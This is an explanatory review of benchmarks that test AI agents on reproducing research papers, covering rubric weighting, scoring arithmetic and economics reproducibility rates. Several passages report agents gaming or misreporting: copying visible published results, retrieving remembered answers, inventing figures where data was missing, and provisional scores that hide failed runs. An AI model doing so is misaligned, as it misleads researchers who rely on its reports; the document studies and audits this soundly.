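| Files created or changed by the rerun | No | No | Yes |

The two leaf types other than Result Match give partial credit. A rubric could consist only of Result Match leaves, since a replication that gets all the paper's results has succeeded by definition. But then an agent that wrote nearly all the code correctly and made one fatal mistake would score the same as an agent that did nothing.

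A simplified version, PaperBench Code-Dev, uses only Code Development leaves, which makes it cheaper to grade. But a judge often can't tell from reading a complicated program whether it is correct. Execution leaves alone wouldn't be enough either, because a program can run to the end and produce nonsense. An agent that submits good code without a `reproduce.sh` can still pass Code Development leaves, but it fails all the others.

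The judge of a Result Match leaf sees files created during the rerun but not the source code, so a submission could pass that leaf with a program that writes the paper's published numbers into a new file without computing anything. It should still fail the related Code Development and Execution leaves, where the judge can read the program. Wu and colleagues are stricter, and require each reported result to come with both the raw output and the analysis that produced it.

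### From leaves to a percentage

A leaf scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Every requirement in the tree also has a weight, which the rubric's writers set according to its importance compared with its siblings, the other requirements under the same parent. The weight is not supposed to reflect difficulty. If a parent has *n* children with scores *s*₁ … *s*ₙ and weights *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, its score is the weighted mean

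*S* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

PaperBench scores the leaves first and works up to the root, whose score is the agent's score for the paper. The benchmark's headline figure is the average of these scores across all 20 papers.

Take an invented paper with three main branches: preparing the data, implementing the method and matching the results. Their weights are 1, 3 and 2. An agent prepares all the data, implements half of the method and matches none of the results, so the branches score 100%, 50% and 0%. The agent's score is

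(1 × 100% + 3 × 50% + 2 × 0%) ÷ 6 = 41.7%

Now suppose the rubric's writers thought that results mattered most, and chose weights of 1, 1 and 4. The same submission scores

(1 × 100% + 1 × 50% + 4 × 0%) ÷ 6 = 25%

Both sets of weights are defensible. A reader might prefer the first for judging whether agents can write research code, but would prefer the second for judging whether they can finish a replication. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

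Weights can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose a second agent prepares all the data and implements only 30% of the method, but gets that part working and matches 25% of the results. It scores 40% with the first set of weights, just behind the first agent's 41.7%, but 38.3% with the second set, well ahead of the first agent. A small difference between two agents on one paper may therefore reflect the writers' priorities as much as the agents' ability.

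The weighted mean also ignores dependencies between requirements. Starace and colleagues list each requirement's children in order, with later ones depending on earlier ones, but they don't record exactly which requirements each leaf needs. A Result Match leaf can pass even if the judge has failed the code behind it, and both grades count toward the score.

Salunkhe and colleagues avoid weights by choosing a single result from each paper in advance. They pick the experiment that needs the fewest resources but still supports the paper's central claim. For a paper on adapting models that process both images and text, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a particular set of images, and an agent has to get within a set tolerance of that number in an experiment it ran itself. This approach needs no tree, and adding a new set of papers each year would take relatively little human work. But the score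 depends heavily on which result is chosen, and an agent that reproduces that result may be unable to reproduce the rest of the paper.

### How much the rubrics differ

PaperBench's rubrics vary enormously in size and in the mix of leaves. The table shows five of them.

| Paper | Leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenges in Training PINNs* | 1,963 | 126 | 1,815 | 22 |
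| *What Will My Model Forget?* | 921 | 872 | 28 | 21 |
| *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* | 437 | 306 | 124 | 7 |
| *Bridging Data Gaps in Diffusion Models* | 172 | 55 | 46 | 71 |
| *Stochastic Interpolants with Data-Dependent Couplings* | 69 | 58 | 7 | 4 |
| All 20 papers | 8,316 | 3,674 | 4,076 | 566 |

The paper on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which researchers train to solve the equations of a physical system, has almost a quarter of all the leaves in PaperBench, and 1,815 of its 1,963 leaves are Execution leaves. This is probably because its experiments involve training many networks with different settings and the rubric lists the runs separately. The paper on stochastic interpolants, a technique for generating images, has only 69 leaves. Half of the rubrics have fewer than 200 leaves.

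Each paper contributes a twentieth of the headline score regardless of how many leaves it has, so the PINN paper counts for 5%. A leaf's share of its paper's score is its weight divided by the total weight of its sibling group, multiplied by the same fraction for each requirement above it, up to the root. In the invented example, the method branch has 3 of the 6 points of weight. If it contains two equal leaves, each is worth ½ × ½, or 25% of the paper's score. If the results branch, with 2 of the 6 points, contains 20 equal leaves, each is worth ⅓ × 1/20, or about 1.7%.

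Because the shares always add up to 100%, the average leaf is worth about 0.05% of the score for the PINN paper and 1.4% for the one on stochastic interpolants. Only 7% of PaperBench's leaves are Result Match leaves, but they could account for much more than 7% of the score if they are in small, heavily weighted branches. Readers therefore can't infer much about an agent's score from how many of PaperBench's 8,316 requirements it passed.

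PaperBench grades thousands of separate requirements, so Starace and colleagues argue that the number of papers understates the benchmark's size. But leaves in the same rubric often pass or fail together. If an agent's script for the PINN paper crashes before training starts, all 1,815 Execution leaves fail because of one bug. For estimating how an agent would do on a new paper, PaperBench is therefore closer to a sample of 20 papers than to one of 8,316 requirements.

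## How much of the authors' work to give the agent

PaperBench (Starace et al.) bans the use of the original authors' repositories, so agents have to write all their code from the paper. Other benchmarks give agents more to start with, and how much they give determines which skill the test measures.

LaLonde's training study could supply three kinds of task, and researchers have built benchmarks of each kind. If his code had survived, a designer could give it to the agent with the data, and the agent would only have to get an old program running and find the $886 in its output. The designer could instead delete the few lines that run the regression and ask the agent to rewrite them. Or the designer could provide only the data and a description of the method, and the agent would have to work out which men to include and how to code each variable.

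### All of the code

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, gave agents the authors' code and data for 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science. They took the papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit code in "capsules" along with the software it needs. They filtered 5,090 capsules using ten criteria. For example, the code had to be in Python or R, finish in under 45 minutes, run with a fairly simple command, and give nearly the same results each time.

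For each paper, the team wrote questions about the code's output, such as a neural network's accuracy at a certain point in training or a correlation shown in a plot. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly, and each task has at least one question that is too open-ended to guess. The team got the correct answers by running the code three times by hand, and allowed some leeway on the 17 of 181 questions whose answers varied between runs. An agent can therefore pass by reporting the number the code produces, even if the paper prints a different one.

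Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. Agents get a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for automatically rebuilding the right software environment, only at the medium level.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do | Best score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The full output of a successful run | Find the answers | 60.0% |
| Medium | The code, a Dockerfile and instructions | Run one command, then find the answers | 57.8% |
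| Hard | The code and a README | Install the software, work out the right command, run it, then find the answers | 21.5% |

The scores are for CORE-Agent, a scaffold the team adapted from the general-purpose agent AutoGPT. The team tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 45 of the papers, having used the other 45 for development.

The scores at the easy and medium levels are almost the same, so running code in a ready-made environment added very little difficulty. Installing the software was the hard part. Siegel and colleagues describe agents that repeatedly tried to install the same library until they reached their $4 spending limit. Raising the limit to $10 increased GPT-4o's score on the development papers only from 26% to 31%. Agents also had trouble reading the results, especially when they had to pick the right chart from several. At the easy level, CORE-Agent correctly answered 88% of the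 questions about text but only 59% of those about images.

In 2024, then, the hard level mostly tested whether an agent could set up software and read charts. Human replicators spend a lot of time on both, but neither requires much understanding of the paper's method.

Those scores are now out of date. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's authors, announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that agents had mastered the hard level. A week earlier, his team had published a result for Claude Opus 4.5, a new Anthropic model at the time. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that some of the grading was wrong. The team agreed after three days of checking.

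On the team's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored much higher with one scaffold than with another. It succeeded on 19 of 45 papers (42.2%) with CORE-Agent and 35 (77.8%) with Claude Code. The Claude Code run also cost less, at $87 instead of $169. Human reviewers then raised its score from 78% to 95%, according to the news site Aigazine.

On these figures, the new scaffold accounts for about 36 of the 53 points between 42% and 95%, and corrected grading for the other 17 or so. The split is approximate because the same grading errors may also have cost CORE-Agent some points, in which case its true score was above 42% and the scaffold contributed less. Either way, the first result badly understated the model's ability.

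"Solved" applies only to papers like these. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, criticises CORE-Bench for using a source that favours projects already known to be reproducible. Ordinary packages are much less reliable. Siegel and colleagues themselves cite checks in which other researchers failed to reproduce 484 of 1,008 finance studies and 128 of 203 economics studies, despite having the code and data. An agent that scores 95% on working code could still be poor at repairing broken code or recognising when it can't be repaired.

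### Most of the code

A benchmark can adjust its difficulty by changing how much of a paper's code the agent has to write. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such benchmark, AutoExperiment, built by deleting functions (named blocks of code) from the code of four machine-learning papers. The agent gets the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report results within 5% of those from the original code.

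The four papers contain 85 suitable functions, averaging 26 lines each. The team can delete any one of them or any combination from the same paper, which gives 977 possible tasks with two functions missing and 275,990 with five. They tested agents on up to 100 tasks for each number of missing functions. Each attempt was limited to 30 minutes and $1 of language model use.

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing |
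|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

By the time five functions were missing, most models passed almost nothing. Kim and colleagues see this as evidence that moving from reproduction to replication is hard even for the best models. But scores would fall steeply even if agents found each function just as easy to write in a group as on its own, because an agent has to get all of them right. If it succeeds on one function with probability *p*, and its successes are independent, it succeeds on *n* functions with probability

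*P* = *p*ⁿ

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *p* is 0.365, so the formula predicts 13.3% for two functions and less than 1% for five. The actual score for two was 9.6%, but with 100 tasks the difference could easily be chance. Only GPT-4o mini did clearly worse than its prediction of 7.3%. Most of the fall in scores therefore comes from having to get several functions right, and the scores are only weak evidence that agents do worse on each function when more code is missing.

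The same arithmetic shows why writing a whole paper's code is so hard. An agent would need to succeed on each function about 97% of the time to have an even chance of getting 20 functions right. These models are now old, so how the scores decline is more informative than the scores themselves.

When only one function was missing, GPT-4o often wrote it fairly well without access to the paper, presumably because the surrounding code shows what the function receives, what it must return and often what its name is. The paper's text became more important as the team deleted more functions. A test with one small gap therefore largely measures how well an agent reads code, and only larger gaps show whether it can turn a written method into a program.

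Debugging is the other skill involved. In 69% of runs the agent's first attempt crashed. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the one-function tasks when it could choose its own next step, fix errors and try again, but only 8.3% when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

AutoExperiment's designers deleted functions at random from a list of essential ones. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead deletes the code for a published paper's own contribution, and the agent has to write a replacement that beats the authors' version. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, set 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics. One task is an original code-breaking challenge, and the other 47 draw on 44 papers.

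One task uses SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up AI video generation. The slowest step is attention, in which the model compares every part of the video with every other part. SVG-EAR computes some of these comparisons exactly and estimates the rest, choosing which to compute exactly so that the error stays small. Mang and colleagues deleted the code that makes this choice and the code that produces the estimates. The agent receives a repository in which the rest of the program still calls the missing functions, and it may edit only the files that contained them.

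The agent has five hours and no internet access, so it can't download the original. At any point it can submit a version of its code and get a score on a set of practice workloads. When it finishes, it names one version as final, and the team's software tests that version on workloads the agent has never seen. To pass, it must meet a threshold on every measure in every one of these workloads. For SVG-EAR, one of the thresholds is

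agent's running time ≤ 0.96 × authors' running time

Three measures of picture quality must also stay very close to the authors' values. An agent that restored the authors' code perfectly would fail this task, because its code would be no faster. FrontierCS 2 therefore tests whether an agent can improve on a paper, and a high score does not show that it can follow one. The design does help with contamination, because on a task like this an agent that remembers the published code from training still has to find something better.

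The best of the 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 28 of 48 tasks, or 58%. Every other agent passed fewer than half, and 16 tasks were not passed by any agent. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the public leaderboard had grown to 20 models by early December. Claude Opus 5.5 was still first, followed by two of Google's Gemini 4 models with 26 passes each. With one attempt at each task, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a two-task lead is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

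The pass rule is strict enough to reject some impressive work. In the SVG-EAR task, GPT-6 Astra replaced the authors' predictions of the error with direct measurements. It generated every clip faster than the authors' method did, and its videos were, on average, closer to what the full calculation would produce. It failed because two clips missed a quality threshold. An agent can also beat the authors on everything the task measures and still produce something less useful. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the fastest circuit for deciding which data packet a network device should send next, but the circuit was among the largest and cannot handle workloads as big as those the original was built for.

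An agent that rebuilds a known contribution can still bring ideas of its own, so Faisal's claim that the benchmark tests code and not ideas is too strong. In a task about looking up a database entry without revealing which one, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 borrowed a technique that disk arrays use to recover lost data. Its design sent far fewer bytes per lookup than the authors' or any other passing agent's. But this improvement doesn't count toward the pass rate, and Mang and colleagues noticed it only by reading the submitted code.

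### The data and the method, but no code

Kohler and colleagues withhold all the code but provide the data. They started with 109 papers that the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of social science research, had examined. Of these, 59 had reproduced perfectly, and 48 of those also had usable data and tables that software could extract. The final set of 29 economics papers and 19 political science papers has 5,149 regression coefficients.

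Agents work from a model-written summary of each paper's methods and from its results tables with the numbers blanked out. The summary covers the data sources, the filters, how the authors constructed each variable and the formula for each regression. The system also checks its table descriptions for stray numerals. It hides the results because agents in early versions could see them and often copied them.

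The drawback is that agents depend on a summary that may be wrong or incomplete. To see how much the summary matters, the team gave two agents a looser prose description for each of ten papers. Grades fell by about a third of a letter on average, which was within the normal variation between runs.

Two audits check for cheating. In the first, a program searches the agent's logs for forbidden files and web addresses, and a language model rates each run from clean to severe violation. A person inspects suspicious runs, and the team repeats any in which information leaked. The second audit searches the agent's program for statistics typed in as plain numbers, with no calculation connecting them to the data. This can catch an agent that types in a famous coefficient it remembers from training, which the first audit could miss because the agent would not need to open a forbidden file.

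Neither audit would catch an agent that used a remembered result to choose between two defensible analyses. The team looked for effects of memory by comparing five papers published before the models' training data ended with five published afterwards. They found no significant difference, but ten papers are too few to rule out an effect.

The simplest measure of success is whether a coefficient has the right sign, meaning that the agent found an effect in the same direction as the paper's. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode, got 91% of signs right, and the worst got 75%. But 68% of the published coefficients are positive, so an agent that always guessed "positive" would score 68% without looking at the data. One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and perfection an agent covers:

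(agreement − 68) ÷ (100 − 68)

The best agent covers 72% of the distance and the worst covers 22%. Both used GPT-5.4 but in different scaffolds, with the worst running in mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode's agent made more than twice as many tool calls as the others and cost more to run.

A more demanding measure is whether the agent's coefficient falls within the 95% confidence interval around the published one, or

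|*b*(agent) − *b*(published)| ≤ 1.96 × *s*

where *s* is the published standard error. The best agent managed this for over 80% of coefficients, and even the worst did so for more than half. This is still lenient. A confidence interval allows for the chance differences between one sample and another, but here the agent and the authors analysed the same sample. If a paper reports an effect of 10 with a standard error of 4, any answer from 2.2 to 17.8 counts as a match, including answers that come from the wrong set of people. On the strictest measure, the strongest agents got more than 40% of their coefficients exactly right after rounding.

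All these percentages exclude coefficients the agent never produced. The best agent produced 86% of the coefficients it was supposed to. If the missing ones count as failures, its score for signs falls from 91% to about 78%, and its score for confidence intervals from 80% to about 70%.

The agents' results also varied between runs. The team had two agents attempt each of 20 papers three times. More than 80% of tables stayed within one letter grade, but between 25% and 32% of the coefficient comparisons differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. A researcher using such an agent to check one important number would be unwise to rely on a single run.

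To find out why agents failed, Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the agent's code with the original code for every number graded B or worse. GPT-5.4 attributed the largest share of the differences to the papers, which described their methods too vaguely or in ways that didn't match the original code. The agents' mistakes were the next largest cause, and missing data and faulty summaries accounted for many of the remaining differences.

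One dataset, for example, recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper's authors did not state which number meant Democrat. Claude Code guessed 100, while OpenCode's agent correctly guessed 200. The better agents worked from the same vague descriptions but had fewer failures of this kind because they more often guessed correctly what the authors had done. Some of the largest errors had simpler causes, such as an agent reporting cents where the authors had reported dollars.

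The ranking of causes is tentative. When people checked 53 of the differences, they agreed that 49 were real but confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of those. They judged six causes wrong and were unsure about ten. The share of differences attributed to agents also changed when a Claude model assigned the causes instead of GPT-5.4.

If vague papers are the main cause of failure, it is unclear whether a low score on this kind of test should count against the agent or the paper. Someone measuring agents would want to remove the ambiguity, since even a skilled agent can't know an undocumented code for "Democrat". PaperBench tries to do this with addenda in which authors clarify what they left vague. Someone checking papers would want to keep the ambiguity, because an agent's wrong guess may expose a gap that human readers had also been filling with guesses. Kohler and colleagues conclude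 that the code should be the authority on what researchers did, and the paper should explain why they did it. That is a good argument for publishing code, and also a reason to give it to an agent that is checking whether a published number is right.

### No paper at all

Several well-known benchmarks test research engineering without giving the agent a paper to replicate. Mang and colleagues describe two. MLE-bench compares an agent's work with the leaderboards of contests on Kaggle, a data-science website, and RE-Bench compares it with the work of human experts who had the same amount of time. A third, MLAgentBench, has agents carry out machine-learning experiments, and Kohler and colleagues class it as a test of the quality of an agent's code.

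MLE-bench and RE-Bench let the agent choose its method, but a replicator who drops an awkward group from the sample or switches to a more modern estimator has not checked the published analysis. A strong score on either benchmark is therefore good evidence that an agent can build things, but much weaker evidence that it will faithfully follow someone else's method when it could have chosen a better one.

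## Choosing economics papers when the published result may be wrong

A paper's published result may be wrong, and a benchmark that treats it as the ground truth will then mark down an agent that does the analysis correctly. How much this matters depends on how common such papers are. Say that a fraction *r* of a benchmark's papers have results that anyone could obtain from the authors' materials, and that an agent succeeds on a fraction *a* of those. If it never matches a wrong figure by luck, then

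score = *r* × *a*

A score of 40% could come from a mediocre agent (*a* = 47%) working on papers of which 85% are sound, or from an excellent agent (*a* = 95%) working on papers of which 42% are sound. Economists have estimated *r*, the share of sound papers, several times, and their results include both 42% and 85%.

### How often economics papers reproduce

In *The Reproducibility of Economics Research*, Herbert, Kingi and colleagues (2021) asked undergraduates to reproduce articles from the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, which has required authors to post data and code since its first issue. The students had only the posted files, could not contact the authors, and gave up on a problem after about a week.

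Of the 162 articles that did not depend on confidential data, the students fully reproduced 68, or 42%. They partly reproduced another 69 and failed to reproduce 25. In 16 of the failures, the code ran but produced different numbers, and nobody could work out why. Of the 68 successes, 24 needed complex changes to the code.

The students had some discretion over what counted as a partial success. They recorded 12 failures and 2 partial successes among the 24 articles from 2011, compared with 13 failures and 67 partial successes among the 138 from all other years. The share of full successes was 42% in both groups, so whoever handled the 2011 articles probably just applied a stricter standard for partial success.

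The study's published version, from 2024, has slightly different counts. According to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *Post-publication Replication*, the team assessed 274 articles, set aside 122 because of data access, and attempted 152. The 68 full successes are 25% of the articles assessed and 45% of those attempted. Including the 66 partial successes raises the rate to 88% of those attempted.

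The choice of denominator matters even more for the Social Science Reproduction Platform, a website where researchers, most of them students, record their reproduction attempts on a ten-point scale. A paper with no data or code gets a 1. A result that reproduces from data the authors had already processed gets at least a 5, and one that reproduces from the raw data gets a 10. In *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis*, Brodeur, Sung and colleagues (2025) analysed the records for 330 economics papers. They counted a paper as reproducible only if every result checked could be regenerated from raw or processed data. About 30% of the papers passed, 14% from the raw data and 16% only from processed data.

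More than half of the 330 papers had been "abandoned", meaning someone looked for the files and did not find enough to start. Leaving those papers out raises the rate from 30% to 69%, so the low figure mostly reflects missing files. The 30% figure also isn't a fair estimate for economics as a whole, because nearly all the abandoned papers came from the Institute for Replication's list of articles without public materials. Brodeur, Sung and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, since students who find no files usually pick another paper and record nothing.

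The highest rate, more than 85% of published claims reproduced, comes from the Institute's own mass reproduction. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports on 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, from 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. Independent teams repaired file paths and installed missing packages without counting either as a failure. All the journals required data and code, and most had a data editor who checked them before publication. Most teams chose their article from a shortlist, and about a quarter of them said the time it would take had influenced their choice.

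| Check | Papers | Papers without usable data | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* | 162 articles, 2009–2018 | Left out | All tables and figures match, apart from rounding | 42% |
| Social Science Reproduction Platform | 330 economics papers, mostly recent | Counted as failures | Every result checked reproduces with minimal effort | About 30% |
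| Mass reproduction | 110 articles, 2022–2023 | Counted as failures, but rare in these journals | Results reproduce after routine repairs | Over 85% |

Part of the gap reflects a real improvement. In the 12 journals of the mass reproduction, the share of papers with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to close to 90% in 2021–2023. A benchmark designer can expect most recent papers from such journals to reproduce, but can't expect the same of economics papers more widely, and so needs to know which of those are sound before grading agents on them.

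A paper's results can be reproducible and still be wrong. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of their studies, not counting trivial ones such as broken file paths. Some data files contained many duplicated records, and some authors had mislabelled who received the treatment. The true share is probably higher, because only about 30% of the packages included both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. The replication teams also reran the analyses with other defensible choices, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Only 45% did when a team changed how the outcome was measured.

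A paper's results can reproduce perfectly and still be wrong because of a coding error. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of housing discrimination whose code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". The main findings changed significantly after other researchers fixed the error. An agent that ran the original code would have matched the published tables and earned full marks on most benchmarks.

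### Asking the agent for a verdict

REPRO-Bench, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built, makes judging the paper the task. The agent receives the paper, its replication package and a list of the main findings, and must give the paper one of four scores:

- **1:** the main findings do not reproduce.
- **2:** the code contains minor errors or inconsistencies, but the main findings hold.
- **3:** the analysis is correct, but the paper reports it slightly wrongly.
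- **4:** the main findings reproduce fully.

One paper scored 3 because of a rounding mistake. A calculation gave 3.848, which the authors seem to have rounded to 3.85 and then to 3.9. The correct figure to one decimal place is 3.8.

The ground truth comes from reports by people who had already checked each paper. Of the 112 papers, 92 are from the mass reproduction. Most of those hold up well, so Hu and colleagues added 20 from sources where they expected problems: 11 from other Institute for Replication reports that had found errors, 7 from a database of retracted papers, and 2 whose problems researchers had publicised on Twitter. In the final set, 20 papers have a score of 1, 36 a score of 2, 8 a score of 3, and 48 a score of 4.

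Hu and colleagues tested three existing agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best was CORE-Agent, a scaffold that Siegel and colleagues had built for CORE-Bench. It gave the right score to 21.4% of the papers. Hu and colleagues note that guessing at random among the four scores would get 25%. An agent that always answered "4" would be right on 48 of the 112 papers, or 43%.

The headline figure understates CORE-Agent's judgement because it mostly measures how often the agent finished the job. CORE-Agent returned a valid score for only 52 papers and got 24 of those (46%) right. It produced no usable answer for the other 60, which counted as wrong.

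Hu and colleagues then created REPRO-Agent by adding instructions to CORE-Agent. They described a four-phase workflow and warned of common problems, such as the statistical program Stata writing its error messages to a log file instead of the screen. They also told the agent to write down a provisional score at the start, so that it would always have an answer to submit. Accuracy rose to 36.6%.

REPRO-Agent gave valid scores for 104 papers and got 41 right, or 39%. That is lower than CORE-Agent's 46%, though CORE-Agent may have finished only the easier papers. Much of REPRO-Agent's improvement could come from answering more often. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, warn that a provisional score can hide a failed attempt, which anyone using the tool to check papers would want to know about.

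Zhang and colleagues' own system uses separate agents to set up the software, to run the code and save the results, and to compare those results with the paper. Also using GPT-4o, it scored 44.6%, or 50 of the 112 papers, two more than always answering "4" would get right. Zhang and colleagues then audited the benchmark and found problems in 13 entries, including wrong labels and findings that the package could not support. On the corrected version, their system scored 50.9%, while always answering "4" would score 45.5%.

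The system looks much better at catching bad papers, but it also flags many others wrongly. It gave a score of 1 to 17 of the 20 papers that deserved it and to 32 of the other 92. Only 17 of those 49 scores were correct, so an editor who acted on them would wrongly accuse about two authors for every one whose paper had a real problem.

Most of the false alarms came from trouble running the code rather than flaws in the research. In 14 cases the system could not set up the software, and in 7 it started from the wrong script or ran the scripts in the wrong order. Hu and colleagues' agents made similar mistakes, often concluding that data was missing when the file was in another folder. REPRO-Bench has no way to record "could not run this", so an agent that can't run the code tends to give the paper a 1. An agent could therefore flag every bad paper without ever getting a program to work.

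Zhang and colleagues' system correctly labelled only 14% of the papers with a true score of 2. These papers have small coding errors that take careful reading of the code to find, because the results match. The agents that Hu and colleagues tested also often skipped careful checks. When they wrongly gave a 4 to a paper that deserved a 1, they had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42% of cases.

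GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and later agents are far better at installing software and running other people's code, as the near-perfect CORE-Bench scores of late 2025 showed. They should therefore raise fewer false alarms. It is less clear that they would also find the subtle errors, because an agent can get a program to run without checking whether it does what the paper describes.

### Keeping only results that reproduce

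SocSci-Repro-Bench, released in June 2026, leaves out flawed papers so that agents aren't penalized for the papers' errors. It contains 221 questions about 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. None is from economics, but the method would be easy to apply there because economics papers come with the same kind of replication package.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes a benchmark whose designers ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that were identical to the published ones every time. They rejected a question about a value from a study of vaccine misinformation because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. They also included 10 questions that nobody could answer from the available files, usually because the original authors could not share some of the data. The correct response to those is "No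 Data".

The agents got the code and data but not the paper. Research assistants removed titles, authors' names and result files from the packages, and the agents had no web access. The designers ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, three times each.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every question correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
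| Questions with no answer because the code failed | 0% | 17.8% |
| "No Data" questions answered correctly | 100% | 100% |

Since a careful person got every answer from the same files, an agent's wrong answer can't be blamed on the paper. Much of the difference between the agents came from how well they repaired the replication packages, which were full of file paths that worked only on the authors' computers and needed software packages that nobody had listed. Claude Code fixed all of these problems by itself. Codex often didn't, even when the designers gave it extra instructions for fixing them. With the same prompt as Claude Code, Codex answered only 47.2% of the questions correctly.

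Because a high score could also come from memory, the designers asked the agents to name each paper's title, authors, journal and year from the anonymised files. Claude Code got all four right for 6 of the 54 papers, and Codex for none. Neither agent did noticeably better on papers published before its training data ended than on later ones. An agent might remember a number without being able to name its source, but the two results together make it unlikely that memory explains much of the scores.

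They found more reason for concern in CORE-Bench. On its 28 social science papers, both agents answered every question correctly when they could see titles and authors' names. After the designers removed this information, Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%. They conclude that the agents had been retrieving some answers instead of computing them, in which case CORE-Bench's published scores are too high. But the drop could also have come from broken code, because editing names out of files and folders can break the scripts that refer to them. After the change, Codex failed to run the code on 16.7% of the questions, up from none.

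The designers then repeated the main test with the paper included, as REPRO-Bench does. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. Codex also got the code to run more often. The paper presumably helped Codex work out which script produced which table.

But on the "No Data" questions, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%, and Codex's from 100% to 90%. The agents tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that the data was missing. Claude Code gave a false answer in 11 of 30 attempts (ten questions, three runs each). Its overall score still rose because these questions make up less than 5% of the benchmark.

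In another test, the designers gave the agents the paper and told them to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the published ones. Claude Code answered 70% of the "No Data" questions correctly, and Codex 60%. The designers present Claude Code's result as a drop from 100%, but that was its score without the paper. With the paper and ordinary instructions it scored 63.3%, so the pressure to agree made no clear difference. The pressure did seem to affect Codex, which fell from 90% to 60%. There were only ten questions, which is too few to conclude much more.

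The "No Data" questions are also a mild test of scepticism. Each one gives "No Data" as an acceptable answer, and the agent only has to notice that something is missing. None of the questions involves a paper whose code runs without crashing but is wrong.

### Testing claims on new data

ReplicatorBench, which first appeared in February 2026, tests how well agents replicate published studies using new data. Its current version has 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences, 10 of them in economics. They come from SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which human teams tested published claims. Before analysing the data, each team wrote down what would count as success, typically a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The claims met these criteria in 20 of the 39 studies. The Center for Open Science, which helped to build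 the benchmark, says it includes both successful and failed replications so that agents have to recognise when a result does not hold.

Nguyen and colleagues divide the work into stages and grade each one, for a total of 3,128 checkpoints.

1. **Extraction:** the agent reads the paper and fills in 24 facts about the claim, data and method. For 19 of the studies it also searches the web for data on which to test the claim.
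2. **Design:** it writes a plan for the replication, which a language model compares with the human team's plan on 30 points.
3. **Execution:** it runs the analysis, and the judge checks 10 steps, such as installing the right software and fixing errors.
4. **Interpretation:** it compares its results with the original ones and decides whether the claim met the criteria.

Nguyen and colleagues give every agent the data that the human team used, so that agents that fail to find the data can still be tested on the later stages. They also provide code in the easier setting, while in the harder one the agent has to write its own.

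The table gives results for the easier setting, with every program translated into Python. The judge was GPT-4o.

| | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at least one of the right data sources | 63% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Found all of them | 16% | 16% | 11% | 16% |
| Execution score | 95 | 95 | 80 | 69 |
| Same verdict as the human team | 77% | 67% | 62% | 49% |

The agents were worst at finding data. GPT-5 found everything it needed for only 3 of the 19 studies, and more than 90% of the links it returned were wrong. A test that supplied the data would not have revealed this weakness. The weakness matters in practice because a researcher testing an old claim usually starts with no data.

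GPT-5 agreed with the human team on 30 of the 39 claims, compared with 20 for an agent that always answered "criteria met". With so few studies, GPT-5's lead of four claims over o3 could easily be chance. Its 77% agreement rate is also less impressive because it started with the humans' data and working code. If it had run the code and read the output correctly, it should have reached the same verdict nearly every time.

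An agent can run the code and still get the wrong answer. In one failed attempt, GPT-4o was translating a program from the statistical language R and left out the step that loads the data, so the program crashed. It fixed the crash by loading a file called `data_clean.rds`. The original program used `data_clean_5pct.rds`, but both files existed, so the new version ran without an error and led to the wrong conclusion. Translation can change results even when people do it. In the mass reproduction, teams recoded 23 analyses in different software and found differences in 13, three of them major.

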